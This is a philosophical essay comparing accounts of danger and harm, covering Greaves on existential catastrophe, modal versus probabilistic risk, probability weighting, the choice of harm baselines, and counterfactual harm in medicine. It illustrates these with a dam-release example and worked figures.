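We can measure an event's severity by what it actually does or by what it was likely to do. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) compares the two for events about as bad as the early extinction of humanity. One possible definition counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Another counts it as one if it causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of that future.

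Suppose someone helps a stranger across the road. The slight delay changes which people are born, and a century later this leads to a permanent world dictatorship. Helping the stranger destroyed most of the value of humanity's future, but it did not reduce expected value, because nobody could have foreseen the result and refusing to help was just as likely to lead to it. Greaves finds it a little strange to call the help a catastrophe, though she sees no serious problem in doing so.

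Suppose a dictatorship takes over the world with only a 1% chance of ever being overthrown, but people soon overthrow it. The takeover destroyed most of the expected value of the future, although little value was lost in the end. Greaves thinks the small chance of escape shouldn't stop us from calling such a takeover an existential catastrophe. In the terms used here, the takeover was extremely dangerous even if the harm turned out to be limited, unlike the road crossing, which caused harm but wasn't dangerous.

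Greaves writes the condition as a comparison of two losses. With C for the event, it is:

expected value now − expected value if C happens > α × (expected value now − expected value if humanity painlessly dies out at once)

Here α is a large fraction, such as 0.5 or 0.9. Both sides are differences on the same scale, so the comparison doesn't depend on the scale's zero or unit. The same method works for smaller losses. Suppose Ben's utility would be 6 if he lost his farm altogether, which is 68 less than his 74 after a hold. A release lowers his utility by 17, a quarter as much on any scale we choose. A quarter is easier to interpret than a loss of 17, though we still have to choose the benchmark outcome.

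How we interpret "if C happens" also affects what counts as a catastrophe. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that has secretly made itself permanent. Its subjects hope to overthrow it until they discover that they can't. The probability of a good future falls sharply given that discovery, so if we used ordinary conditional probabilities, we would have to call the discovery a catastrophe. But the discovery only reveals a catastrophe that has already happened. Greaves prefers a method called counterfactual imaging, which evaluates the discovery by what it would cause. This method shifts probability to possibilities in which people make the discovery, without changing the probability that the dictatorship is permanent.

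The definition of danger should also read "given a" as "if the agent did a", with everything that a doesn't influence left as it was. Otherwise, switching on a flood siren would wrongly count as endangering everyone who hears it, because the sound is evidence of a flood.

### Whose probabilities

At the dam everyone agreed on the weather. If they didn't, the danger of a release to Ana would depend on whose probabilities we used. With her threshold at 30, it equals the probability of a wet year minus the probability of a dry one:

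- The controller thinks a wet year has probability 0.1 and a dry one 0.3, so its figure is −0.2.
- Ana remembers the last flood and thinks a wet year has probability 0.4 and a dry one 0.2, so her figure is +0.2.
- The best forecast available gives 0.2 and 0.3, so its figure is −0.1.

Using the controller's probability estimate would reward wishful thinking, and using Ana's would mean that a rumour could make a release more dangerous without any change in the river. The controller's beliefs still matter when deciding whether to blame it, and Ana's fear is a good reason to show her the forecast.

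Using objective chances might avoid the need to choose whose probabilities to use, but if the laws of physics already fix the weather, the chance of a wet year is either 1 or 0. The danger a release poses to Ana is then +1, 0 or −1, depending on a fact nobody can know yet. Greaves considers using the chances from higher-level theories instead. In everyday physics, for example, a fair coin has a 1/2 chance of landing heads, whatever is happening to its atoms. President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war in the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", and he could have been right even in a deterministic world. But chemistry, psychology and political science describe the world at different levels, and it isn't clear which level's chances to use.

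Greaves leans towards evidential probabilities, meaning how likely something is given a body of evidence. These probabilities are difficult to apply to events that have already happened. If everyone has known since 2010 that a permanent dictatorship took over, then in 2023 the takeover is part of the evidence, and supposing that it happened doesn't lower the expected value of the future any further. One solution is to use the probabilities from just before the event.

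The definition of danger already avoids this difficulty, because it uses the evidence available before the action. This evidence should include whatever the agent could have obtained with reasonable effort. Otherwise the controller could keep the danger low by not reading an alarming forecast.

### How easily it could happen

Some philosophers think that danger isn't mainly a matter of probability. Duncan Pritchard, writing in The Philosophers' Magazine, gives the example of Alex Honnold, who climbed El Capitan without ropes. Honnold is so skilled that he was unlikely to fall, yet he was taking an enormous risk, because one misplaced foot would have killed him. Pritchard also imagines a lottery in which the holder of the drawn number dies. Each player's chance of dying is tiny, but any of them would die if just a few balls fell differently.

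On Pritchard's modal account, the less the world would have to change for a bad outcome to happen, the higher the risk. To show how this differs from probability, he compares two bombs with the same odds of exploding, fourteen million to one. One explodes if six particular numbers come up in the national lottery. The other explodes if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst football team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next speech. Pritchard considers the lottery bomb much riskier.

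Ebert and colleagues presented the two cases to 105 people. Respondents tended to prefer the bomb that needed the strange events, but most said the risk of an explosion was the same for both. The preference might also come from doubt about the odds. A bookmaker quoted Ebert and colleagues 5,000 to 1 for a football upset similar to the one in the example, and three independent events with those odds would all happen about once in 125 billion attempts. People who don't believe the odds of fourteen million to one for the second bomb may think it is less likely to explode.

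A probability account of danger can also explain why Honnold's climb was dangerous. It treats danger as an increase in the probability of harm, and the climb made him far more likely to die that day than if he had stayed on the ground. The deadly lottery counts against the modal account when we vary the number of tickets. As *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* notes, each ticket's win is equally close to the actual world however many tickets there are. The modal account therefore assigns the same risk to a lottery with a hundred players and one with a hundred million, but anyone forced to play would much prefer the larger one.

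Ebert and colleagues raise another problem, which concerns decisions. Someone about to drill into the wall of a 1970s house in Western Australia wants to know the risk that it contains asbestos. No possible world is closer to the actual world than the actual world itself. So if the wall contains asbestos, the risk is as high as it could be, and the driller can't judge the risk to be low without first judging that there is no asbestos. Pritchard has replied that a person can reasonably judge closeness from limited information. That explains how the driller might be reasonable and mistaken, but the driller needs to be able to say truly that the risk is low while accepting that the wall might contain asbestos.

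Ebert and colleagues suggest keeping probability alongside a different measure, based on how abnormal an event would be. An event is abnormal if it would need a special explanation. On this measure, a risk can be low even if the bad event happens. The measure also supports the common inference that if the car is unlikely to break down and traffic is unlikely to be bad, the risk of being late is low. On both the modal account and the abnormality account, the risk that at least one of two things happens is no higher than the greater of the two risks.

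This is a defect in a measure of danger. If a dam can fail in a hundred independent ways, each with probability 1 in 1,000, the probability that it fails is about 9.5%. An inspector who dismissed each way as negligible would miss most of the danger. *Uncertainty, Change, and Three Accounts of Risk* adds that the modal account must rate any radical change to the world as a low risk, even when history gives us good reason to expect such changes, because a radically different world is by definition distant.

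The modal account is more useful as advice about prevention, especially when nobody trusts the probabilities. With a backup valve, more has to go wrong before the dam fails. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if three valves in the same building each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing is higher than one in a billion, because a single fire could destroy them all. An engineer who asks how little would have to change for everything to fail is likely to think of the fire.

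### Small probabilities and the driverless car

People often treat small probabilities as larger or smaller than they are. *Quantifying Harm* explores what this means for a measure of harm with the case of a company that makes driverless cars. On each trip, a car that drives at the speed limit has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a fatal accident. At 80% of the limit the chance is 1 in 2,000,000. A fast, safe trip has a utility of 1, a slower safe trip 0.9, and death −1,000,000. The expected utilities are approximately:

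- at the limit: 1 − 1 = 0
- at 80% of the limit: 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4

The slower car is better by 0.4, but most people in the example prefer the faster one, even after they have heard the figures.

Expected harm gives the same answer as expected utility. The paper divides trips into three contexts. In almost all of them the passenger survives at either speed. In 1 in 2,000,000 the passenger dies only at the higher speed, and in another 1 in 2,000,000 the passenger dies at both speeds. With a default utility of 1, driving slowly causes a harm of 0.1 on nearly every trip. Driving at the limit causes a harm of about 1,000,000 in the context where only the higher speed is fatal, which averages 0.5 over all trips. Deaths that would happen at either speed don't count, because the choice of speed doesn't cause them.

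To match what people prefer, the paper applies a weighting function w to each probability before multiplying it by the harm:

weighted expected harm = w(p₁) × harm₁ + w(p₂) × harm₂ + …

If w maps a probability of 1 in 2,000,000 to 0 and a near-certain probability to 1, the harm of driving at the limit becomes 0 while the harm of driving slowly stays at 0.1, so driving at the limit now counts as less harmful.

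The utility drivers assign to death could also explain the preference, without any weighting. If utilities come from people's choices, choosing the faster car is evidence about how bad they think death is. The two speeds have equal expected utility when death has a utility of about −200,000. Anyone who assigns death a higher utility, say −100,000, can choose the faster car without misjudging any probability. We can't tell from the choice alone whether these drivers ignore small risks or value the time they save enough to accept them.

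People also overweight small probabilities. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer found that the switch increased the number of deaths. *Quantifying Harm* cites the common explanation that people underweight rare events they know from experience and overweight those they know from descriptions. The paper uses this to explain a puzzle from the philosopher Alastair Norcross, in which five million people each face a one-in-a-million risk of dying. If the risk comes from driving to buy headache pills, they seem to suffer less harm than five million headaches. If it comes from a poisonous gas, they seem to suffer more harm than one premature death. The two risks seem different because driving is familiar and the gas is frightening, even though the expected number of deaths is five in both cases.

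This explains well why people react differently, and a company or government may need it to predict reactions, but it is a poor reason to build the weights into a definition of danger. Over a billion trips, driving at the limit would kill about 1,000 people and driving more slowly about 500. If w were 0 for each trip, the definition would ignore the extra 500 deaths. There is also no single set of weights to use, since the same person may ignore a risk on the road and dread an equal one from a gas leak.

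Weighting each context separately also makes the result depend on how finely we divide the contexts. If the company divided its trips by street and minute until every context had a probability of 1 in 2,000,000, all the weights would be 0 and no speed would count as harmful. In 1982 the economist John Quiggin proposed weighting outcomes partly by their rank from worst to best, which makes the weights add up to 1 and removes this dependence. But his proposal doesn't tell us which weights are right, and a rule that gave the worst outcomes a weight of 0 would still ignore the 500 deaths.

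The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes pessimism, expecting bad outcomes more than the evidence warrants, from caution, avoiding them even if the average result is worse. Overweighting small risks in a definition would make it pessimistic when we probably wanted it to be cautious. The car company can be cautious by assigning a lower utility to death, or by rejecting any speed at which expected deaths exceed a fixed limit. Either way, it can still tell its customers the true odds.

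## Choosing the baseline for comparison

Most of the dam figures so far compare releasing the water with holding it, so holding is the baseline. The baseline action can never count as dangerous, because an action compared with itself has a danger of 0. If we make releasing the baseline instead, holding has a danger of +0.1 to Ana and −0.3 to Ben with both thresholds at 30.

Swapping the two actions only reverses the sign of the danger. It changes the harm more thoroughly, because gains in one kind of weather don't cancel losses in another. To find the expected harm of an action to a farmer, we count how much worse off it leaves the farmer in each kind of weather than the baseline would have, count 0 if it leaves the farmer no worse off, and average the results:

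- Release, compared with a hold: 0.2 × 70 = 14 for Ana, and 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 17 for Ben.
- Hold, compared with a release: 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 25 for Ana, and 0 for Ben.

If the dam has always held its water, a controller who releases it harms both farmers. If the dam has always released its water, a controller who holds it back harms Ana, and one who releases it harms nobody. The utilities and the weather are the same in both cases. Who has done the harm depends on custom or entitlement, so people who agree on every number can still disagree about who has done it.

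### What would have happened otherwise

On the counterfactual comparative account, an act harms someone if she would have been better off without it. *Counterfactual harm* calls this the most widely accepted definition of harm. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) specifies that "without it" refers to the closest possible world in which the event doesn't occur, meaning the course of events that differs least from the actual one.

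That closest world need not be one in which the agent does nothing. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, imagines a man who neglects his dog and would have abused it if he hadn't. The dog is better off neglected than abused, so the account implies that the neglect doesn't harm it, and even seems to count the neglect as a benefit. In the same way, a controller who would otherwise have blown up the dam could flood Ana's fields without harming her. (Philosophers discuss cases like these under the name "preemption".)

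The account can also lead to bad advice. Johansson and Risberg show this in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* with an example from the philosopher Erik Carlson. Batman can press one of four buttons. Button 1 would leave him very well off, button 2 slightly less well off, button 3 very badly off and button 4 even worse off. If he pressed button 2, he would otherwise have pressed button 1, and if he pressed button 3, he would otherwise have pressed button 4. On the counterfactual comparative account, pressing button 2 would therefore harm him and pressing button 3 would not. If we always have some reason to avoid harming ourselves, he has some reason to press button 3 rather than button 2, even though it would leave him much worse off.

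The problem arises because each button has its own baseline. If we compared all four buttons with the same outcome, button 2 could never count as more harmful than button 3. A definition meant to guide choices should therefore use one baseline for all the options, and an agent shouldn't be able to lower that baseline by being disposed to do something worse.

### Before, nothing, custom, duty and the best act

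Using the state before the act as a fixed baseline avoids guesses about what might have happened, but it mixes the effects of the act with everything else that changes in the meantime. Immerman describes a patient whose doctor slows a worsening disease without stopping it. The patient ends up worse off than before the treatment, though the treatment helped. If Ben's utility was 70 before the season, holding the water harms him on this baseline, because he drops to 60 in a dry year. The expected harm is 0.3 × 10 = 3, even though the only alternative would have left him at 20.

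Comparing someone's condition with their earlier condition can also miss a harm. In a case from Johansson and Risberg, a boy is recovering from a long illness when his mother gives him a drug that makes some of his symptoms chronic. He is no worse off than before, but she has prevented his recovery.

*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024) defends a refined version on which an event harms a person only if it causes the person to be worse off than before. This deals with the patient, since the disease causes the decline. Immerman objects to such accounts with a case in which someone pushes you out of the path of a car and you skin your knee. The push causes you to be worse off than before, but it saves your life. Zhou's account is about harm in some respect rather than harm overall, so it can accept that the push harms your knee. We would still need another baseline to judge the push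 as a whole.

Immerman prefers to compare an act with doing nothing to the individual affected. Doing nothing is a neutral baseline, unlike abusing a dog. This comparison also separates harm from wrongdoing. A parent who throws a rock at a dog to stop it attacking a toddler harms the dog but does nothing wrong.

It isn't always clear what counts as doing nothing, however. Even breathing uses up a little of other people's oxygen. Immerman leaves open whether "nothing" means "virtually nothing" or neither harming nor benefiting the person, and the second reading would make the definition circular. At the dam, holding the water counts as doing nothing if the gates stay shut until someone opens them, but releasing it does if they open automatically unless someone overrides them. On this baseline, whether Ben has been harmed therefore depends on how the gates work, which neither farmer has any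 reason to care about.

We could instead compare the act with what the agent owed the person. On this baseline, the man who neglects his dog harms it, because he owed it care. But the parent owed it to the toddler to throw the rock, so throwing it didn't harm the dog, which seems plainly wrong. Immerman notes that a police officer accused of harming someone denies the harm by saying "I didn't do anything to him", but only excuses it by saying "I was just doing what I was supposed to." Hanna adds that a falling boulder harms a person just as much if nobody pushed it. The baseline is also less practical, because we would have to settle who has a right to the water before we could say whether a release harms Ben.

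*Counterfactual harm* uses a default action or policy as the baseline, chosen to suit the question. It suggests a placebo for measuring the harm caused by a medicine, and standard clinical practice for negligent medical decisions. Beckers and colleagues object that a doctor can follow standard practice and still harm a patient who turns out to have a very rare allergy to the drug. If standard practice is the default, the doctor's action is compared with itself, so the harm is zero by definition.

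The objection is weaker against a measure of danger, because danger depends on the evidence available before the act, and on that evidence the treatment was a sensible choice. But if standard practice is the baseline, no standard practice can count as dangerous. When doctors routinely bled their patients, bleeding a patient would have had a danger of 0.

The remaining option is to compare an act with the best one available, so the result depends on what else the agent could have done. Beckers and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Seana Shiffrin in which Veronica pulls the drowning Betty out of a river and breaks her arm in the process. Veronica did less than the best for Betty only if she could have rescued her without breaking the arm. This baseline is also very demanding. Johansson and Risberg imagine Batman giving Robin a very good set of golf clubs when he could have given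 him an even better one. It would be odd to say that the present harmed Robin, as this baseline implies.

### A default utility

Beckers and colleagues use a level of utility as their default instead of an act. In *Quantifying Harm*, the amount of harm is the smaller of the default utility and the alternative outcome's utility, minus the actual utility, and never less than zero:

harm = max(0, min(default utility, alternative utility) − actual utility)

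If there are several alternatives, the harm is the largest figure any of them gives. If the act didn't cause the outcome, the harm is 0.

With the default as a baseline, people don't count as harmed just because they miss some extraordinary benefit, and the comparison with the alternative also excludes cases where nobody could have done better for them. Beckers and colleagues mention diseases for which surgery can give only temporary relief. After successful surgery, a patient is still worse off than the normal default of being alive and healthy, but the surgery hasn't harmed the patient.

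The tipping case illustrates both limits. Alice's bill is $100, and the waiter's utility is the tip in dollars divided by 100, so the customary $20 tip sets his default utility at 0.2.

| Alice's cash | Her tip | Calculation | Harm to the waiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $5 | She has no better alternative | 0 |
| $5 | $1 | min(0.2, 0.05) − 0.01 | 0.04 |
| $30 | $1 | min(0.2, 0.30) − 0.01 | 0.19 |
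| $30 | $20 | min(0.2, 0.30) − 0.20 | 0 |

If Alice wanted to maximise the waiter's utility, she would have to empty her wallet. To avoid harming him, she can stop at $20.

The choice of default can also decide between the medicine (utility 0.5) and the surgery (1 if it cures, 0 if it kills) in *Quantifying Harm*. If surgery kills with probability p, the paper gives these expected harms:

| Default utility | Medicine | Surgery |
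|---|---|---|
| 1 (full health) | 0.5 | p |
| 0.5 (life on the medicine) | 0 | 0.5p |

A patient who regards anything less than full health as unacceptable should choose surgery if p is below 0.5, which also maximizes expected utility. If the default is 0.5 instead, the medicine is always less harmful.

The figures in the top row are the average gaps between full health and the patient's outcome. The formula gives different figures if the alternative outcome is what the other treatment would have done for the same patient. When surgery kills, the medicine would have given 0.5, so surgery's expected harm is 0.5p. The medicine does no harm when surgery would have killed the patient, so its expected harm is 0.5 × (1 − p). Surgery is still less harmful exactly when p is below 0.5, so the advice doesn't change.

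At the dam, we can apply the formula by comparing each action with the other in the same weather:

| Default utility | Ana, release | Ana, hold | Ben, release | Ben, hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| 60 | 10 | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| 80 | 14 | 25 | 17 | 0 |

With the default at 80, the results are the same as when we compared the two actions directly. With the default at 30, Ana's figures are her expected shortfalls. Both actions can harm her, so we no longer have to decide which action is normal, but we do have to decide what level of utility is normal for her. Releasing is more harmful to Ana if her default is between 10 and 40, and holding is more harmful if her default is above 40.

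*Quantifying Harm* also allows the default to be a range. If guests at a child's birthday party usually bring a present costing between $15 and $20, a cheaper present harms the child, a more expensive one benefits the child, and one within that range does neither. This seems closer to how people think than a single-point default, which makes every loss a harm and every gain a benefit.

### Failing to help

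The philosopher Ben Bradley objects to the counterfactual comparative account with an example in which Batman buys golf clubs for Robin, but the Joker persuades him to keep them. Robin would have been better off if Batman hadn't kept the clubs, so the account implies that Batman harmed him. Bradley thinks Batman merely failed to benefit Robin. A useful baseline should avoid that result but still imply that a doctor harms her patients if she lets them die of a curable disease.

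| Baseline | Batman keeps the clubs | A doctor treats nobody |
|---|---|---|
| What would otherwise have happened | Harm, if he would have given them | Harm, if she would have treated them |
| State before the act | No harm | Harm |
| Doing nothing | No harm | No harm |
| Standard practice | No harm | Harm |
| Best available act | Harm | Harm |
| What the person was owed | No harm | Harm |
| Normal level of utility | No harm | Harm |

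Defenders of the counterfactual comparative account have two replies about the clubs. Justin Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) discusses Archie, who buys a hat for Jughead and then decides to keep it. On Hanna's reading, Klocksiem's point is that Archie's intention was so unstable that he probably wouldn't have given the hat away anyway. If so, Jughead lost nothing when Archie changed his mind. Hanna agrees when the motive is selfish, but imagines a case in which Archie keeps the hat only because a fashion critic has convinced him that Jughead won't like it. Archie might well have given it away if he hadn't been convinced.

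Hanna replies that Batman does harm Robin a little. The Joker harms Robin by getting Batman to change his mind, which prevents the gift. Batman's change of mind has the same effect on Robin, so it must be harmful too. Hanna suspects that people resist this conclusion because they more readily call an act harmful when they think it is wrong.

That is consistent, but it makes harm less useful as a guide. If Batman were about to give Robin a fortune and changed his mind, he would do Robin a very large harm. Hanna replies that a large harm needn't be morally important. But then someone who wants to know which harms to avoid needs a further theory.

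A default utility handles the golf clubs example more easily. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so he doesn't fall below his default when Batman keeps them. Beckers and colleagues say that if Batman were a professional golfer and had bought clubs for Robin, his caddy, before every season, Robin could reasonably expect a set and would be harmed without one. Refusing to tip and keeping the clubs have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities, so only the default distinguishes them. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default.

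A default utility also describes what the waiter can expect without identifying who should provide it. If Alice leaves nothing, a stranger at the next table could have left $20 for her, and under the formula, his failure to do so is a harm of 0.2, just like hers. To exclude the stranger, we have to leave his choice out of the model or add a rule about whose job it was to tip. Similarly, Beckers and colleagues allow that failing to water a neighbour's plants can cause harm, but we need to know who promised to water them before we can blame that person instead of everyone on the street.

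Immerman accepts that failing to act is never a harm. In his example, someone looking after a niece at the beach ignores her while she drowns. He calls this extremely bad, though not as bad as drowning her, and says that an omission can be very wrong without being a harm. This is a reasonable use of the word "harm", but a definition of danger has to count omissions. Swimmers need to know that they are more likely to drown if the lifeguard goes home early, and a definition that excluded omissions would give this a danger of 0.

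*Quantifying Harm* criticises *Counterfactual harm* for using "no treatment" as the default action in one example, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody. The criticism is fair to that baseline, but *Counterfactual harm* recommends standard practice as the default for negligence. On that baseline, a doctor who withholds a standard cure harms her patients. *Counterfactual harm* also weighs harm against expected utility, so an option that does no harm can still be the wrong choice.

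*Quantifying Harm* has a similar difficulty with omissions. Five patients will die unless they get organs, and a hospital could save them by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by. The paper sets everyone's default at their current state of health and concludes that leaving Billy alone harms nobody. But the patients will die, which is worse than their default, and the hospital could have prevented it, so under the paper's formula, leaving Billy alone harms all five. To avoid this result, we would have to set the patients' default at death, which is what they can expect without Billy's organs. That may be the right default, but we would be choosing it because we already think that the patients have no claim on Billy.

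### People who would not otherwise exist

Some acts affect who is born. Johansson and Risberg imagine that Betty can create a boy, Bamm-Bamm, who will have a good life overall but will probably get a lethal disease at age ten. She creates him, and he dies soon after his tenth birthday. If she hadn't created him, he would never have existed, so it is hard to see how he could have been better off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

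Most of the baselines fail here. Bamm-Bamm was in no state before he existed, and if Betty had done nothing, he would not have been there to be better or worse off. A default utility would let us compare his ten years with a normal life, but the formula also needs the utility of the alternative, which is never existing. If never existing has a utility of 0 and his short life has a positive utility, creating him does no harm. If never existing has no utility at all, the formula can't be evaluated.

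Philosophers disagree about whether such an act can be harmful. Bradley (2012), in *Asymmetries in Benefiting, Harming and Creating*, argues that bringing someone into existence can harm or benefit her. Gardner (2014) argues that it is a mistake to define harm without any comparison, but that harm may still help to solve the non-identity problem. According to Johansson and Risberg, Gardner's view is one of several accounts that ask whether a person would be better off without the state an act causes. On these accounts, creating the boy harmed him because Betty's act caused him to have a lethal disease, and he would have been better off without the disease.

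Johansson and Risberg object to the simplest account of this kind with an example. A hundred fans are queuing to cure Batman, and the first gives him a pill that makes him moderately well off. The last fan has an equally good pill that also tastes of strawberries. If Batman hadn't been moderately well off, he would have got the strawberry pill and been slightly better off. The account therefore implies that the first fan harmed him by curing him. Johansson and Risberg think it may be best to suspend judgement about Bamm-Bamm.

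Unruh's *A Hybrid Account of Harm* recognises two kinds of harm: a loss of well-being compared with before, and the presence of ill-being. Bamm-Bamm's suffering can count as ill-being even if we don't compare it with never having existed.

The definition of danger applies to Bamm-Bamm's case in a similar way. If Betty doesn't create him, the probability that he has a bad life is 0, so the danger of creating him is the probability that he falls below his threshold. If the threshold is a life of normal length, creating him is very dangerous to him, although his life would be well worth living. It seems better to use a much lower threshold for acts of creation, such as a life that isn't worth living. Otherwise we would call it dangerous to have any child who was likely to fall slightly short of normal.

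### Whether to give up on harm

In *Doing Away with Harm* (2012), Bradley argues that ethicists should stop using the notion of harm and replace it with better-behaved notions. He asks that a definition of harm fit the clear cases and not depend on whether an act was wrong. He thinks the counterfactual comparative account faces seemingly fatal counterexamples and that no rival has won general support. He calls harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" that should "go the way of phlogiston", the substance chemists once believed burning things gave off.

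Beckers and colleagues reply that the counterexamples disappear once we use a better theory of causation and add a default utility. This gives sensible verdicts in many of the cases. But those verdicts depend largely on the default, which we often choose by asking which verdict seems right, so it isn't surprising that they match our intuitions.

Hanna replies that the cases are weaker evidence than Bradley thinks. People tend to picture the worst harms when they think about harm, and they confuse harm with wrongdoing. If we accept that some harms are trivial, the claim that Batman harmed Robin is no longer absurd. We then have to give up the popular idea that there is always a strong reason not to harm.

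Johansson and Risberg suggest that harming someone is simply adversely affecting her well-being, and that earlier attempts to reduce this to causes or counterfactuals were mistaken. Their account doesn't settle unclear cases, which they regard as an advantage. It gives no method for calculating an adverse effect, so we can't use it to determine whether a release does Ana more harm than a hold.

They also object to letting harm vary with the context. A controller following the rule "do no harm" needs a single answer, because it can't release the water relative to one baseline and hold it relative to another. Stating the baseline only partly meets this objection. "A release has an expected harm to Ben of 17 compared with a hold" is true regardless of the speaker or local custom, and it seems to be the kind of better-behaved notion that Bradley wanted. But it doesn't tell the controller whether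 holding is the right comparison. If Ana and Ben disagree about that, they are disagreeing about their claims to the water, and giving them the figures for both baselines at least makes this clear.

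## Choosing between a net change in risk and harm to individuals

We can compare an action with a chosen baseline by the overall results, or case by case, keeping losses separate from gains. The definition of danger compares overall results. With Ana's threshold at 30, we get the danger of −0.1 from a release by subtracting the bad years it prevents from the bad years it causes. The danger would also be −0.1 if a release caused no new bad years and prevented a third of the bad years in the baseline.

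In medicine the cases are different people, so this subtraction offsets the patients a treatment kills against the patients it saves.

### Two treatments with the same death rate

*Counterfactual harm* describes two invented treatments for a disease that kills half of the patients who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 20% of patients die. Compared with no treatment, each has a danger of 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so they are equally safe under the definition.

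The two treatments affect individual patients differently. These are the results for 100 patients, assuming that treatment 2 is as likely to kill someone who would have recovered as someone who wouldn't:

| Without treatment | With treatment | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | Lives | 30 | 40 |
| Dies | Dies | 20 | 10 |
| Lives | Lives | 50 | 40 |
| Lives | Dies | 0 | 10 |

Treatment 2 kills ten people who would have lived if their doctors had left them alone, and treatment 1 kills nobody. (*Quantifying Harm* uses a different test of causation and finds that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%.)

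According to *Counterfactual harm*, doctors systematically favour treatment 1. That is easy to believe, since few doctors would want to wonder whether their medicine had killed someone who was about to get better. A patient who can't tell which row of the table she is in has less reason to care which treatment she gets, because both give her an 80% chance of living.

### Benefit minus harm

To measure harm, *Counterfactual harm* compares what happened to a person with what would have happened to the same person under a default action, which is no treatment in this example. Suppose action a led to outcome y. For each outcome y* that the default might have produced, we multiply its probability, given what we have observed, by the utility lost, and count gains as 0:

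harm = sum over y* of P(y* under the default, given that a led to y) × max(0, utility of y* − utility of y)

The expected counterfactual harm of a is the average of this over the outcomes that a might lead to. Let survival have a utility of 1 and death a utility of 0. A patient who dies after treatment 2 had an even chance of surviving without it, so the harm is 0.5. Treatment 2 kills with probability 0.2, so its expected harm is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The expected harm of treatment 1 is 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died anyway.

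Swapping the two utilities in the formula gives the benefit instead of the harm. *Counterfactual harm* proves that the two are related as follows:

expected utility of a − expected utility of the default = expected benefit of a − expected harm of a

In any single case, the change in utility equals the gain minus the loss, since at least one of these is 0. The same is true of their averages over all cases, so treatment 1 raises expected utility by 0.3 − 0 = 0.3, and treatment 2 raises it by 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

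The theorem also holds for Ana. Compared with a hold, a release gains her 20 in a normal year and 50 in a dry year, so its expected benefit is 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 50 = 25. Subtracting its expected harm to her, 14, leaves 11, which is the amount by which the release raises her expected utility.

If we add the same amount to an action's expected benefit and its expected harm, its expected utility stays the same. Someone who thinks that harming people is worse than failing to benefit them therefore has to give harm extra weight. For choices about treatment, the rule would be to treat only if:

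probability of benefit > (1 + λ) × probability of harm

Here λ is 0 for someone who weighs benefit and harm equally, and it rises with aversion to harm. Treatment 2 fails the test once 1 + λ reaches 4, because its benefit of 0.4 then only equals its weighted harm. If it were the only treatment available, a doctor who gave harm that much weight would treat no one, and half of the patients would die instead of a fifth. In Ana's case, a release fails the same kind of test once harm counts about 1.8 times as much as benefit.

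### Whether harm should count for more

The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want doctors to consider harm to individuals as well as average results. *Quantifying Harm* reports that they interpret "first, do no harm" as a reason to give harm more weight than benefit, and that they seem to suggest the rule above without stating it. In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, the statisticians Dawid and Senn (2023) call this approach "dangerously misguided" and defend standard statistical decision theory, which considers only the outcomes that patients actually get.

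Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, distinguish counterfactual harm from what they call interventionist harm. A treatment does a patient interventionist harm if it gives a lower average utility than the alternative among patients who match her on the features that doctors can measure beforehand and know to be relevant. Compared with no treatment, neither treatment 1 nor treatment 2 does interventionist harm.

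Whether an action does interventionist harm can depend on what we know. While nobody knows the weather, a release does Ana no interventionist harm, because it raises her average from 52 to 63. If we know from a reliable forecast that the year will be wet, a release does her interventionist harm, because she will get 10 instead of 80.

Sarvet and Stensrud argue that interventionist harm fits medical ethics better. If the profession accepts two treatments with equal death rates, a doctor who prescribes either has met the standard of due care, even if some patients who die on one would have lived on the other. This shows that the doctor isn't negligent, but she may still have harmed a patient, since people can cause harm without being at fault.

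Their other argument is that if the outcome is death and policy-makers give harm extra weight, then in general "more people will die". Supporters of the extra weight can reply that killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that we almost never learn whether a patient would have lived under the other treatment, so nobody can check whether such a policy is working. This is a serious problem for a public health service, but sometimes we can be fairly sure what would have happened, such as when a healthy person has an injection and dies of an allergic reaction minutes later.

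The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Jonas Mikhaeil attacked the extra weight in 2025 with an example about Russian roulette. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, restate it. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. We score each gun by the probability that it spares a player whom the other would have killed, but we give the safer gun only half credit. If the results of the two guns are independent, the scores are:

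- the 1/6 gun: 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42
- the 1/7 gun: 1/2 × 6/7 × 1/6 = 3/42

The player should therefore choose the gun that is more likely to kill him. Gelman and Mikhaeil conclude that utilities of this kind can lead to nonsensical choices.

Koch and colleagues reply by applying the same numbers to a courtroom. Suppose a judge can release people before trial, in which case 5/6 of them avoid being rearrested, or require cash bail, in which case 6/7 do. On the same assumption of independence, bail prevents the rearrest of about 14% of people and causes the rearrest of about 12% who would otherwise have avoided it. They argue that a judge might reasonably worry more about the harm the state causes through coercion, and release people even though slightly more of them will be rearrested.

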